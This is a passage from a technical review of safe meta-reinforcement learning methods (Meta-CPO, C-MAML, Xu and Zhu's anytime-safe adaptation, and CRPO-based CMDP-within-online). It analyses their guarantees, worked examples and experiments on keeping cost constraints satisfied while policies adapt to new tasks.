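Cho and Sun argue that the meta-policy's performance never falls from one outer step to the next. In slightly simplified notation, their argument is

$$J(\theta_{n+1})-J(\theta_n)\;\ge\;\bar J(\phi^{k+1})-\bar J(\phi^{k})\;\ge\;\bar L-\bar C\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}.$$

Here $\bar J(\phi^k)$ is the average reward of the task-specific policies after $k$ inner steps, $\bar L$ is their average estimated gain, and the last term bounds the error of that estimate using the largest KL divergence in any state. The right-hand inequality extends the standard analysis of KL-limited updates to an average over tasks. If the steps are small enough, the error stays below the gain.

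Cho and Sun base the left-hand inequality on the claim that the updated meta-policy is at least as good as the average task-specific policy, provided that step sizes are well chosen and the inner updates stay within the outer KL limit. If $J(\theta)$ means the meta-policy's reward before adaptation, a simple case contradicts this claim. Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ on one task and $(-1,0)$ on another, and steps have length at most 1. By the linear estimate, each task-specific policy gains 1 on its own task, but any shared step has an average gain of zero because it gains on one task what it loses on the other. The argument therefore also requires the tasks to agree, at least roughly, on the direction of improvement. Cho and Sun extend the analysis to cost by analogy with CPO, which guarantees only that the cost stays within the limit plus an error term.

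Their implementation also departs from the theory. The solver could not handle many parameters or use the shortcuts that let CPO work with $H$ without storing it, so Cho and Sun replaced the KL limit with a limit on the Euclidean length of the step. They acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee and take several inner steps to reduce the problem. The solver also restricted them to small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units in the experiments. They report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks.

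### Meta-CPO's experiments

Cho and Sun built three environments with Safety Gymnasium, a library of simulated robot tasks with costs. In Point-Circle and Car-Circle-Hazard, the agent runs in a circle while staying within a safe region, and the car must also avoid hazards. In Point-Button, it has to touch the right button and avoid the others, along with hazards. Each meta-training iteration used five tasks with five inner steps on each. The test tasks were larger or more crowded than the training ones, and their ranges barely touch the training ranges:

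| Environment | What varies | Meta-training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| | Wall distance as a share of the radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
| Point-Button | Number of buttons and of hazards | 3–6 | 6–10 |
| | Range over which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

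Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with TRPO, which limits the KL divergence of each update but has no cost constraint, a meta-learning version of TRPO, and CPO without meta-training. They report that Meta-CPO brought the cost below the limit on the test tasks, while the other methods were unstable or failed. In Car-Circle-Hazard, they trained with a cost limit of 10 and tested with a limit of 5, and Meta-CPO met the tighter limit. They plot the costs as curves averaged over three random seeds and give no table of final values.

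The failures of the two TRPO baselines are expected because neither method has a cost limit. The comparison with plain CPO is more useful and suggests that practice on other tasks helps a constrained method adapt. However, the experiments did not include a version of Meta-CPO that skipped the derivative through the constrained step, so they do not show how much that derivative contributes. Even when the average cost curve is below the limit, the agent may have exceeded the limit on individual tasks.

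### C-MAML: a cost limit on the starting policy

*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) presents C-MAML, which avoids differentiating through the inner problem. The inner loop runs a constrained learning method on each task. The outer loop uses a first-order approximation that treats the derivative of the adapted parameters with respect to $\theta$ as the identity matrix, so it computes the gradient at the adapted policy and applies it directly to the starting policy.

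This saves a great deal of computation, but it drops the information about how the starting policy's slack affects adaptation. Daaboul and colleagues compensate by constraining the starting policy as well. In this report's notation, and with one cost limit $d$ for all tasks, their outer objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\Big[J_i(\pi_{\phi_i})-\lambda\big(J_{C,i}(\pi_{\phi_i})-d\big)-\eta\big(J_{C,i}(\pi_\theta)-d\big)\Big].$$

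The multiplier $\lambda$ penalises adapted policies that exceed the limit, and $\eta$ does the same for the starting policy $\pi_\theta$. The $\eta$ term is useful because the agent runs $\pi_\theta$ first on a new task, and MAML's outer objective leaves out that policy's reward and cost. However, like Meta-CPO's outer constraint, the $\eta$ term applies only to an average over tasks.

C-MAML trains a safety critic on data from all the tasks to estimate the starting policy's cost. A single critic works for every task only if the tasks share the same cost function and limit. Daaboul and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of a robot that must never twist its joints too far in any task. The assumption excludes task families in which each task has its own limit.

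By default, the inner loop uses TRPO with a multiplier that rises and falls with the measured cost, similar to the primal-dual baseline that lagged on Ant-Circle. C-MAML eases the problem by learning the multiplier's starting value during meta-training, so adaptation does not begin with a penalty of zero. CPO can replace TRPO and its multiplier in the inner loop.

### C-MAML's experiments

Daaboul and colleagues tested C-MAML on a simulated point robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. A task is one arrangement of robot, obstacles and goal. The main environment had 106 tasks, each with ten hazards, ten vases and a cost limit of 5 per episode. They compared four starting points for learning a task: random parameters, a policy pretrained with constrained TRPO, a MAML policy trained without constraints, and C-MAML. The agent learned with the same constrained method from each starting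 point.

C-MAML adapted faster than a policy starting from random parameters and kept episode costs close to the limit. The pretrained policy and the unconstrained MAML policy adapted even faster, but at higher cost. The pattern was similar with CPO in the inner loop and a limit of 10. In a separate comparison, Daaboul and colleagues switched off the $\eta$ term and the safety critic. Costs then became more volatile during meta-training, and the agent kept to the limit less consistently during adaptation, though both versions exceeded the limit of 5 at times.

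The problem is clearer in an easier environment with fewer obstacles and a cost limit of 0.75. The C-MAML policy's average cost fell during adaptation but stayed above the limit until the tenth step, so the agent wasn't safe while it was learning. The adaptation tasks in these experiments also appear to be the same arrangements that meta-training used, in which case the results are little evidence of how C-MAML would perform on new ones.

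### Where a step can still break the limit

The delivery robot shows how straight-line estimates fail. Suppose it is on the floor with $\mu=0.25$, where any thrust above 0.25 breaks the speed limit, and each second it draws a thrust from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.02. Its expected cost is about 0.12 per episode, far below the cost limit of 2. Near this mean, the cost rises by about 17.5 per unit of mean thrust, so the straight-line estimate for a mean of 0.3 is 1.9. The true cost at that mean is 19.9, because the robot speeds almost all the time.

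The KL limit exists to prevent such jumps. Even a generous $\delta=0.5$ allows the mean to move by only 0.02, to 0.22, where the true cost is 1.3. That is almost three times the straight-line estimate but still within the cost limit. A Euclidean limit like the one in Meta-CPO measures the change in parameters instead of the change in behaviour. If it allowed a change of 0.1 in the mean, the robot could go straight to 0.3. The same Euclidean step has little effect on a policy whose actions vary widely, but it can completely change one whose actions hardly vary.

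The line search could catch the error if the agent had enough data. But in three trial episodes the robot draws only 60 thrusts, and there is a 69 percent chance that none of them exceeds 0.25. If none does, all the recorded costs are zero, and so are the estimated cost gradient and every cost that the line search predicts. The recorded costs can also all be zero when the current policy is already infeasible. For the robot that speeds throughout 3 in 10 episodes, the true slack is $-4$, but after three episodes without speeding, CPO would compute a slack of 2 and take an unconstrained step instead of a recovery step.

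More data would not remove every error, because the predicted cost covers only the states that the old policy visits. If a faster robot reaches a wet corner that the slower one never reached within 20 seconds, the old data contain no information about the cost there.

Meta-training can make these errors less frequent by choosing a starting policy whose cost is well below the limit, but it does not prevent them. With five inner steps, Meta-CPO runs the starting policy and four intermediate policies on a task before it reaches the adapted one. The inner steps constrain the intermediate policies, but these can still exceed the limit because of the same errors, and neither loop directly constrains the starting policy. Meta-CPO therefore aims for an adapted policy that meets the limit but does not guarantee safe exploration during adaptation.

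## Can every policy tried during adaptation satisfy the constraint?

Meta-CPO is designed to produce a feasible policy at the end of adaptation, whereas Xu and Zhu aim for safe exploration, which they call anytime safety. In their method, meta-training supplies an initial policy that is feasible on every task, and each adaptation step turns a feasible policy into another feasible policy with at least as much reward.

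### One adaptation step

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the meta-policy, with network weights $\phi$. For a single cost on task $i$, Xu and Zhu's adapted policy is the solution of

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_i(s,a)\big]-\lambda D(\pi,\pi_\phi)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\pi_\phi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_{C,i}(s,a)\big]+\lambda_C D(\pi,\pi_\phi)\le d_i.$$

Here $A_{C,i}$ is the cost advantage on task $i$, $A_i$ is the reward advantage, and both averages are taken as in CPO. $D$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_\phi$, averaged over the states that $\pi_\phi$ visits, and $\lambda$ and $\lambda_C$ set the penalties for moving away from the starting policy. Without the last term, the left side of the constraint is CPO's predicted cost. This penalty brings the step close to the stricter update that Achiam and colleagues derived but did not use in practice.

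If $\lambda_C$ is large enough, the left side of the constraint is at least the true cost of $\pi$ on the task, so every policy that meets the constraint is feasible. A large enough $\lambda$ likewise makes the objective, divided by $1-\gamma$, a lower bound on the true gain in reward. The starting policy $\pi_\phi$ scores exactly zero on this objective, because its average advantage over itself and its divergence from itself are both zero. If $\pi_\phi$ is feasible, it also satisfies the constraint, so the problem has at least one solution. The best solution scores zero or more, so the reward cannot fall. The new policy is also feasible, so the same argument applies to the next step. These guarantees therefore depend on the first policy being feasible.

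The problem has a closed-form solution:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(f_\phi(s,a)+\frac1\eta\big[A_i(s,a)-u\,A_{C,i}(s,a)\big]\Big),\qquad \eta=\lambda+(1-\gamma)\,u\,\lambda_C.$$

Here $f_\phi(s,a)$ is the network's score for each action, and $\pi_\phi$ is proportional to $\exp f_\phi$. The sign $\propto$ means that the probabilities in each state are rescaled to add up to 1. The multiplier $u\ge0$ converts cost into units of reward, and a larger $\eta$ makes the policy move less. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and the terms add up. Only these few multipliers need a numerical search, so the step takes little computation.

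In an invented task with one state and three speeds, the starting policy picks each speed equally often. The reward advantages of slow, medium and fast are −1, 0 and 1, and their cost advantages are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The other settings are $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda_C=10$. If the cost limit is far away, $u$ is zero and the new probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the slack is only 0.10, $u$ rises to 1, $\eta$ doubles, and the probabilities become 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. Medium gains the most because it has the same cost advantage as slow and a higher reward advantage.

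The step is also more cautious than necessary. The true expected cost falls by 0.10 in this example, although the limit allowed a rise of 0.10. The distance penalty covers errors in the prediction, but here the prediction is exact because there is only one state.

The charges that the proof requires are much larger than the ones in the example. Xu and Zhu set

$$\lambda=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A^{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \lambda_C=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

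where $A^{\max}$ and $A_C^{\max}$ bound the size of the advantages and $\alpha$ is a further constant of the analysis. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the other constants at 1, $\lambda$ is 18. Even with no cost limit, one step then raises the probability of fast from 33.3 to 35.2 percent, and it takes 42 steps to reach 90 percent. (Xu and Zhu's plots follow adaptation for 15 steps.) With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ would be 198. An implementation with smaller charges adapts faster but loses the proof.

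### Training a meta-policy that is safe everywhere

Meta-training looks for the starting policy that gives the best adapted policies on average, subject to a cost limit on the starting policy itself:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\big[J_i(\pi_i)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,i}(\pi_\phi)\le d_i+\delta_C\ \text{ for every task } i.$$

The tolerance $\delta_C$ is zero in the strict version. C-MAML also limits the starting policy's cost, but only on average over tasks. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) predates both methods. It modified PEARL to optimise both the safety of the policy before adaptation and its performance afterwards. In simulated robot and driving problems, the pre-adaptation policy was significantly safer than PEARL's and more robust when the task distribution shifted.

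Xu and Zhu describe their meta-training as Hessian-free, meaning that it avoids the second derivatives in MAML's outer update. The closed-form policy contains only scores and advantages, with no gradient step to differentiate through. If the multiplier is held fixed, its log-probabilities change with $\phi$ through

$$\nabla_\phi f_\phi(s,a)+\frac1\eta\big[\nabla_\phi A_i(s,a)-u\,\nabla_\phi A_{C,i}(s,a)\big],$$

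minus the average of the same expression over actions. The gradient of an advantage measures how the reward or cost that follows an action changes when the starting policy changes. An algorithm can estimate it from first derivatives, as in ordinary policy-gradient learning. The multiplier depends on $\phi$ too, but there is only one per cost, whereas Meta-CPO has to differentiate through a solver with one unknown for every network weight.

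The constraint covers every task, and a continuous family contains infinitely many. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Xu and Zhu's algorithm finds the task on which the current policy exceeds its limit by the most and computes the cost gradient for that task alone. Suppose one floor in twenty has $\mu=0.25$, the rest have $\mu$ of at least 0.5, and the delivery robot's starting thrust is 0.5. Its cost is 20 on the slippery floors and zero elsewhere, an average of 1, so the policy would satisfy a limit of 2 on the average cost. The worst-task rule would reduce the cost on the slippery floors, but only if the algorithm has sampled one. A batch of five floors contains no slippery floor 77 percent of the time, so how well the constraint is enforced depends on which tasks are sampled.

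Ni and Kamgarpour bound how much a policy's margin can shrink on tasks outside the sample. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities. If a policy has margin $\xi$ on one task, its margin on a task at distance $\varepsilon$ is at least $\xi-\varepsilon L$, where $L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ and costs are at most 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190, so the margin can shrink by up to 0.19 on a task at distance 0.001. The bound is not useful for the delivery robot because its motion is deterministic. Floors with friction 0.25 and 0.24 always send it to different positions, so the distance between the two tasks is 1, the largest possible.

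### How close to optimal?

Xu and Zhu's theorem compares the adapted policy with $\pi^*_{i,\varepsilon}$, the best policy on task $i$ whose cost is at most $d_i-\varepsilon$. Each task thus has its own comparator, a demanding standard that *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (2024) applied to meta-reinforcement learning without safety constraints. Write $b=4\gamma\alpha A_C^{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $bR$, one adaptation step from the best meta-policy gives

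$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i(\pi_i)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i(\pi^*_{i,\varepsilon})\big]-\frac{4\gamma\alpha A^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,V_\varepsilon,$$

$$J_{C,i}(\pi_i)-d_i\le bR-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every task } i.$$

$V_\varepsilon$ and $R$ describe how much the tasks differ. The constants are consistent with a short argument in which $V_\varepsilon$ is the average divergence of the tasks' best policies from the meta-policy, and $R$ is the largest such divergence. The adapted policy has the highest penalised score of all the policies that the constraint allows, including the comparator. The comparator's score is below its true reward by at most twice the penalty for its distance from the meta-policy. This doubled penalty is $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ per unit of divergence, which is the factor in front of $V_\varepsilon$.

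The theorem doesn't guarantee strict safety and closeness to the true optimum at the same time, and the choice of $\varepsilon$ trades one against the other. With $\varepsilon=bR$, the tolerance is zero, so every adapted policy is feasible, but the comparator must stay $bR$ below the limit. With $\varepsilon=0$, the comparator is the true optimum, but the adapted policy may exceed the limit by up to $bR$.

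With $\gamma=0.9$ and the other constants at 1, $b$ is 360. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the limit is 2 and $R$ is 0.01. The strict version requires a comparator with a cost of at most −1.6, which no policy can have. For the comparator to exist, $R$ must be at most about 0.0056. A policy that chooses between two actions reaches that divergence when the probability of one action moves from 50 percent to about 55 percent. With $\gamma=0.99$, $b$ rises to 39,600. The theorem explains why similar tasks and short horizons make adaptation easier, but it gives little indication of how far a simulated robot will end up from its optimum. It also assumes that meta-training solves its problem exactly, which neural network training does not ensure.

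### Experiments

Xu and Zhu tested the method on three simulated locomotion robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance tasks (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). The baselines were Meta-CPO, MAML with a penalty on cost, and Meta-CRPO. Meta-CRPO adapts CRPO, an algorithm that updates the policy to increase reward while the cost is within its limit and to reduce the cost when it is not.

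Xu and Zhu use a stricter cost measure than the Meta-CPO experiments do. For Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, they plot the average reward over the test tasks and the highest cost on any test task, so low costs on other tasks cannot offset a high cost on one. The plotted costs during adaptation are roughly between 9 and 13 in Half-Cheetah and between 5 and 25 in Point-Circle. They report higher reward than the baselines and strict compliance with the limits.

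They also report up to 70 percent faster meta-training and up to 50 percent faster adaptation. These are best-case figures for computing time. Faster computation does not reduce the number of episodes a robot needs on the new task.

Ni and Kamgarpour ran Xu and Zhu's method as a baseline for their own. Their agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid to a goal, and each step in an unsafe cell costs 10. The limit on the discounted total cost is 1.5, with $\gamma=0.9$. Tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the chosen one. All the algorithms started from the same safe policy, and none violated the constraint on ten test tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm had roughly half the regret of the best of the three baselines. The results support the claim that Xu and Zhu's steps are safe when the starting policy is safe, but they come from a small grid where tasks vary in a single number.

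### If the new task has to be estimated

The proof of anytime safety uses the true cost and advantages on the new task, so Ni and Kamgarpour describe the test task as known. This is a strong assumption because, in a problem as small as their grid, an agent that knew its task exactly could compute the best feasible policy by linear programming and skip adaptation.

A robot in a new building has to estimate these quantities from its trials. If the estimated cost of the current policy is too low by $e$, and the estimated average cost advantage of the new policy is too low by $e_A$, the step can produce a policy with a true cost of up to

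$$d+e+\frac{e_A}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an $e_A$ of 0.02 is enough to add 2, the delivery robot's entire limit. The distance penalty offsets part of the error because it is usually larger than the prediction error it covers.

The delivery robot that chooses full thrust with probability 0.1 each second is already at the cost limit on the slipperiest floor. Five trial episodes contain 100 choices, and there is a 21 percent chance that at most seven are full thrust, giving a measured cost of 1.4 or less. If we ignore the charge for distance, an update based on a measured cost of 1.4 may raise the probability of full thrust to 0.13, where the true cost is 2.6. The next step then starts from an infeasible policy, so the argument for anytime safety no longer applies. Even with perfect estimates from then on, that step's optimization problem might have no solution.

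An agent can protect itself by subtracting a bound on the estimation error from the limit, but after a few episodes the bound is very wide. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound for the average of $n$ episodes contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/q)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}},$$

where $K$ is the total number of episodes planned and $q$ is the accepted chance of failure. It assumes costs of at most 1 per step. For $\gamma=0.9$, $K=10{,}000$ and $q=0.05$, this is about 23 after five episodes, although the discounted cost can never exceed 10. It takes about 2,700 episodes to bring it down to 1. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case bounds. An agent that insists on the bound, however, has to keep running its starting policy until the data allow a first move. Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm accepts this delay and limits how long it lasts.

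### Does a common safe policy exist?

Ni and Kamgarpour assume a common safe policy with a positive margin, and they note that Xu and Zhu do too. This assumption is easy to defend for some task families. Suppose a car can see 20 metres ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. Ignoring reaction time, its highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2\mu g\cdot 20}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 6.3 m/s on ice with $\mu=0.1$ and 17.7 m/s on dry asphalt with $\mu=0.8$. A policy that never exceeds 6 m/s is therefore safe on every road in this range, and adaptation can raise the speed on dry ones.

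In this family of tasks, whatever is safe on the most slippery road is safe on all the others. Ni and Kamgarpour use the same property in their grid. They argue that any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at the lower ones, so they use the optimal policy for the noisiest task as the common safe policy. This policy takes a long route along the edge, while the best policy at low noise takes a shortcut between the unsafe cells.

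The order no longer holds if caution is dangerous on some tasks. A car at 6 m/s is a hazard on a motorway, so a family of tasks that includes both icy lanes and motorways may have no single policy that is safe on all of them.

The clearest failure occurs when tasks require opposite actions. Suppose an agent that cannot stop reaches a fork, where the hazard is on the left in some tasks and on the right in others. Hitting it costs 1, the limit is 0.1, and the agent cannot see which task it is in. A policy that turns left with probability $q$ has an expected cost of $q$ on the first kind of task and $1-q$ on the second. These costs add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which exceeds the limit.

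The worst-task rule can only converge to an even split here, since reducing the cost on one side raises it on the other. Xu and Zhu's formulation can accommodate the fork with a tolerance of 0.4, but the starting policy then crashes half the time on every task, and the theorem's limit for adapted policies also rises to 0.5. No algorithm can guarantee a feasible first trial on both kinds of task, because it must choose its first policy before observing the task.

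The agent loses the guarantee of safety on its first trial. If it survives a crash, it learns where the hazard is, and every later policy can have zero cost. A designer can still bound the total number of crashes, to at most one per task if the agent learns from the first. If the crash destroys the agent, no further adaptation is possible.

A policy may still be able to meet a limit on the average cost over tasks. If the hazard is on the left in 19 tasks out of 20, always turning right has an average cost of 0.05, within the limit of 0.1, but the agent is certain to crash in the one task where the hazard is on the right. Li and colleagues measure safety by the highest probability, over all policies, of staying safe for the rest of the episode. That probability is 0.95 at this fork, and it would be 0.5 if the hazard were equally likely to be on either side.

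Small changes to the problem can restore a common safe policy. If the agent can stop before the fork, stopping is safe on every task, although it may earn no reward. If the position of the hazard is part of the state, the rule "turn away from the hazard" is safe on every task. If the agent can gather evidence on the way to the fork, its policy can be safe on both kinds of task only if its actions depend on what it has observed so far.

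## How much does similarity between tasks reduce violations?

No starting policy suits both kinds of task at the fork, because their best policies take opposite actions. If the hazard were always on the left, the agent could reuse the policy it learned on the last task. Most task families fall between these extremes, and Khattar and colleagues worked out how the average violation depends on how similar the tasks are. They presented this work at ICLR in 2023 and claim it gives the first provable guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning.

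Their framework, CMDP-within-online, nests one learner inside another. The inner learner is a safe reinforcement learning algorithm that makes $M$ updates on one task and returns a policy. The outer learner uses the result to choose the starting policy and learning rate for the next task. "Online" refers to online learning, the theory of making a sequence of decisions when the loss from each is known only afterwards.

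### The inner learner: CRPO

The inner learner is constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) developed for a single task. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's reward and costs. If every cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance $\eta$, CRPO takes a step to raise the reward, ignoring the costs. Otherwise, it picks one cost that is too high and takes a step to lower it, ignoring the reward. After $M$ updates, it returns a policy chosen at random from those that passed the cost check.

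The analysis uses a table with one score $w(s,a)$ for each state and action, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\exp w(s,a)$. A reward step adds $\alpha Q(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$ to each score, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A cost step subtracts the same expression with cost in place of reward. If one action leads to 5 more in future cost than another, a cost step with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$ lowers its score by 0.5 relative to the other action's, which reduces the odds of choosing it over the other by 39 percent.

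CRPO has no multiplier that takes time to adjust, so it avoids the lag that made the primal-dual method exceed its limit on Ant-Circle. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Acrobot and Cartpole, with two costs in each and ten random seeds. CRPO's costs settled almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method sometimes enforced the limits too strictly and sometimes too loosely, even with its best-tuned step size. CRPO can also start from a policy that violates the constraints, while Xu and Zhu's adaptation step cannot.

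### The distance from start to optimum

Let $\pi_i^*$ be the best feasible policy on task $i$, and let $D_i$ be its KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the states that $\pi_i^*$ visits. If CRPO evaluates its policies exactly, the returned policy's optimality gap and its expected cost in excess of the limit are both at most

$$\frac{2D_i}{\alpha M}+\frac{4\alpha\, c_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

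Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost in one time step. The first term falls when the start is closer to the optimum, or when the algorithm takes more or larger steps towards it. The second term is the error from taking large steps, so it grows with the learning rate. At the best learning rate the two terms are equal, and the bound becomes

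$$4c_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}\cdot\frac{D_i}{M}}.$$

Cutting the distance from 2.0 to 0.5 therefore halves the bound, as would making four times as many updates. If the best policy always takes the same action, a starting policy at a distance of 2.0 takes that action about 14 percent of the time, and one at a distance of 0.5 takes it about 61 percent of the time.

The bound is more useful for this scaling than for its absolute size. For a grid with 16 cells and four actions, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, a distance of 2.0 gives about $2{,}024/\sqrt M$. The discounted cost can never exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative until $M$ reaches about 41,000 updates. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 4.1 million updates, or 1.0 million if the distance is 0.5. The proof also requires the tolerance $\eta$ to be at least as large as the bound. With few updates, this makes $\eta$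 so large that the cost check never fails, and the cost has no effect on CRPO's updates. Xu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5 in their experiments.

In practice, CRPO has to estimate $Q$ from data, and Khattar and colleagues show in their appendix that this adds terms to the bound that shrink with more updates but do not depend on the starting policy. With a single cost, these terms add roughly $600/\sqrt M$ in the grid example, so cutting the distance from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers the total by just under 40 percent instead of half. They also found that the original CRPO proof overlooked that policies that pass the cost check can be slightly infeasible and therefore get more reward than the best feasible policy. They repair the proof by also assuming that this excess is small on average.

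### The outer learner

The violation on a task depends on the starting policy in a complicated way, and the outer learner only gets the result for the starting policy it chose, so it minimises the bound instead. The bound depends on the starting policy only through $D_i$, and the KL divergence is convex in the starting policy, so standard online learning methods apply.

Computing $D_i$ requires the best policy and the states it visits, and the outer learner has neither. It uses the returned policy instead and estimates which states that policy visits. The data from a task come from many successive policies, so some states appear more or less often than they would under the returned policy. DualDICE, an existing estimation method, corrects for this by estimating, for each state and action, the ratio between how often the returned policy would reach that pair and how often the pair appears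 in the data. It does not require records of which policy produced which data.

The outer learner then takes one or more gradient steps that move the starting policy towards the returned one, most strongly in the states that the returned policy visits often. In a small grid, this amounts to a weighted average of the policies from earlier tasks. If one policy visits a cell nine times as often as another, it gets nine times the weight there. A plain average would give equal weight to a policy that rarely reached the cell and had little training there.

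A parallel gradient step, also with the bound as the loss, adjusts the learning rate. If CRPO moved far from the starting policy on one task, it uses a larger learning rate on the next.

### Measuring similarity by the best policies

Khattar and colleagues define the task-averaged optimality gap and the task-averaged constraint violation over $T$ tasks as

$$\bar R_0=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[J_i(\pi_i^*)-\mathbb E\,J_i(\hat\pi_i)\big],\qquad \bar R_C=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\mathbb E\,J_{C,i}(\hat\pi_i)-d_i\big],$$

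where $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy that CRPO returns on task $i$. They measure task similarity by

$$D^{*2}=\min_{\phi}\;\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_i^*}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\phi)[s]\big],$$

the average distance from the best possible shared starting policy $\phi$ to the tasks' best policies. Despite the name, a smaller value means more similar tasks, and it is zero when one policy is best on all of them.

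This measure compares the tasks' solutions, so it ignores differences in physics that leave the solution unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between thrusts of 0.25 and 1 with probabilities that stay the same every second, so we can treat it as having one state. On floors with $\mu=0.5$ and $\mu=0.6$, the lower thrust is safe and full thrust breaks the speed limit, so the best feasible policy on both floors uses full thrust with probability 0.1. The distance between the two tasks is zero even though the robot moves at different speeds on the two floors.

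If half the floors are wet ($\mu=0.25$) and half dry ($\mu=1$), the best policy uses full thrust with probability 0.1 on wet floors and 1 on dry ones. The best shared start uses it with probability 0.55, which gives a $D^{*2}$ of about 0.53 and an expected cost of 11 on a wet floor, more than five times the limit. If 95 percent of floors are dry, $D^{*2}$ falls to about 0.17, so the tasks count as more similar. But the best shared start then uses full thrust 95.5 percent of the time, and its expected cost on the rare wet floors rises to about 19.

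A small $D^{*2}$ therefore indicates fast learning on average, but the first trial may still be unsafe. In the half-and-half case, a starting policy that uses full thrust with probability 0.1 is feasible on every floor, but its average distance from the tasks' best policies is about 1.15. A method that always starts from this safe policy has a bound about 48 percent higher than one that starts from the best shared policy.

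### Bounds for fixed and drifting environments

If the outer learner could see each task's best policy afterwards and knew $D^*$ in advance, both averages would satisfy, up to constants,

$$\bar R\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}.$$

With estimated policies and state distributions, the bound becomes

$$\bar R\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\hat D^{*2}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}+T^{-1/2}}.$$

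Here $\hat D^*$ is the similarity computed from the returned policies, and $\mathcal E_T$ adds up the errors in the estimated distances. More updates per task reduce these errors, at a rate not given in the theorem, but do not remove DualDICE's optimisation and approximation errors.

Adding practice tasks lowers the bound only slightly once differences between tasks account for most of it. For example, if the hidden constants were 1, $\hat D^{*2}$ were 0.5 and the estimates were exact, going from 100 to 10,000 tasks would lower the bound by only 8 percent.

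In a drifting environment, the best starting policy changes over time, for example as a warehouse floor gets wetter through the autumn. Khattar and colleagues therefore compare the learner with a sequence of reference policies, one per task. The task-relatedness $\hat V_\psi^2$ is the average distance of the returned policies from their own references. The path length $P_T$ adds up how far the reference moves from each task to the next. Leaving out estimation errors and a smaller term, their stated bound is

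$$\bar R\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{M^{3/4}\sqrt T}\sqrt{\frac{P_T}{T}+\hat V_\psi^2}.$$

This rate seems too strong to be correct. It approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, however much the tasks differ, even with a single update per task. But with one update CRPO can only return its starting policy, and no starting policy is close to optimal on two tasks that require opposite actions. The choice of learning rate in the appendix appears to leave out a sum over the $T$ tasks. With that sum restored, the factor in front of the root is $1/\sqrt M$, as in a fixed environment. The bound then improves with more tasks only to the extent that the term under the root shrinks, which requires slow drift and tasks that stay close to their references.

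### Experiments with similar and dissimilar tasks

Khattar and colleagues tested the method on four simulated environments, each with a more similar and a less similar family of tasks:

| Environment | Tasks | More similar | Less similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4 grid) | 10 | Later grids differ from the first by one cell | Chance of a cell being frozen between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Acrobot | 50 | Noise with variance 0.1 in link masses and centres of gravity | Variance 0.3 |
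| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Target speed 0.35–0.65 m/s | Target speed 0–1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction within 45° of straight ahead | Same range, as printed |

In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole incurred a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.3. The other environments penalised links that swung in a prohibited direction (Acrobot), a head too far from its target height (Half-Cheetah) and arm angles too far from 45° (Humanoid). On each test task, CRPO ran ten times from each of five starting policies: the outer learner's choice, a random policy, a policy trained on another task, and two kinds of plain average of earlier policies, one of which, Follow the Average Leader, is updated as tasks arrive. Each run had only 8 updates of five episodes each in Frozen Lake and 5 updates in Acrobot.

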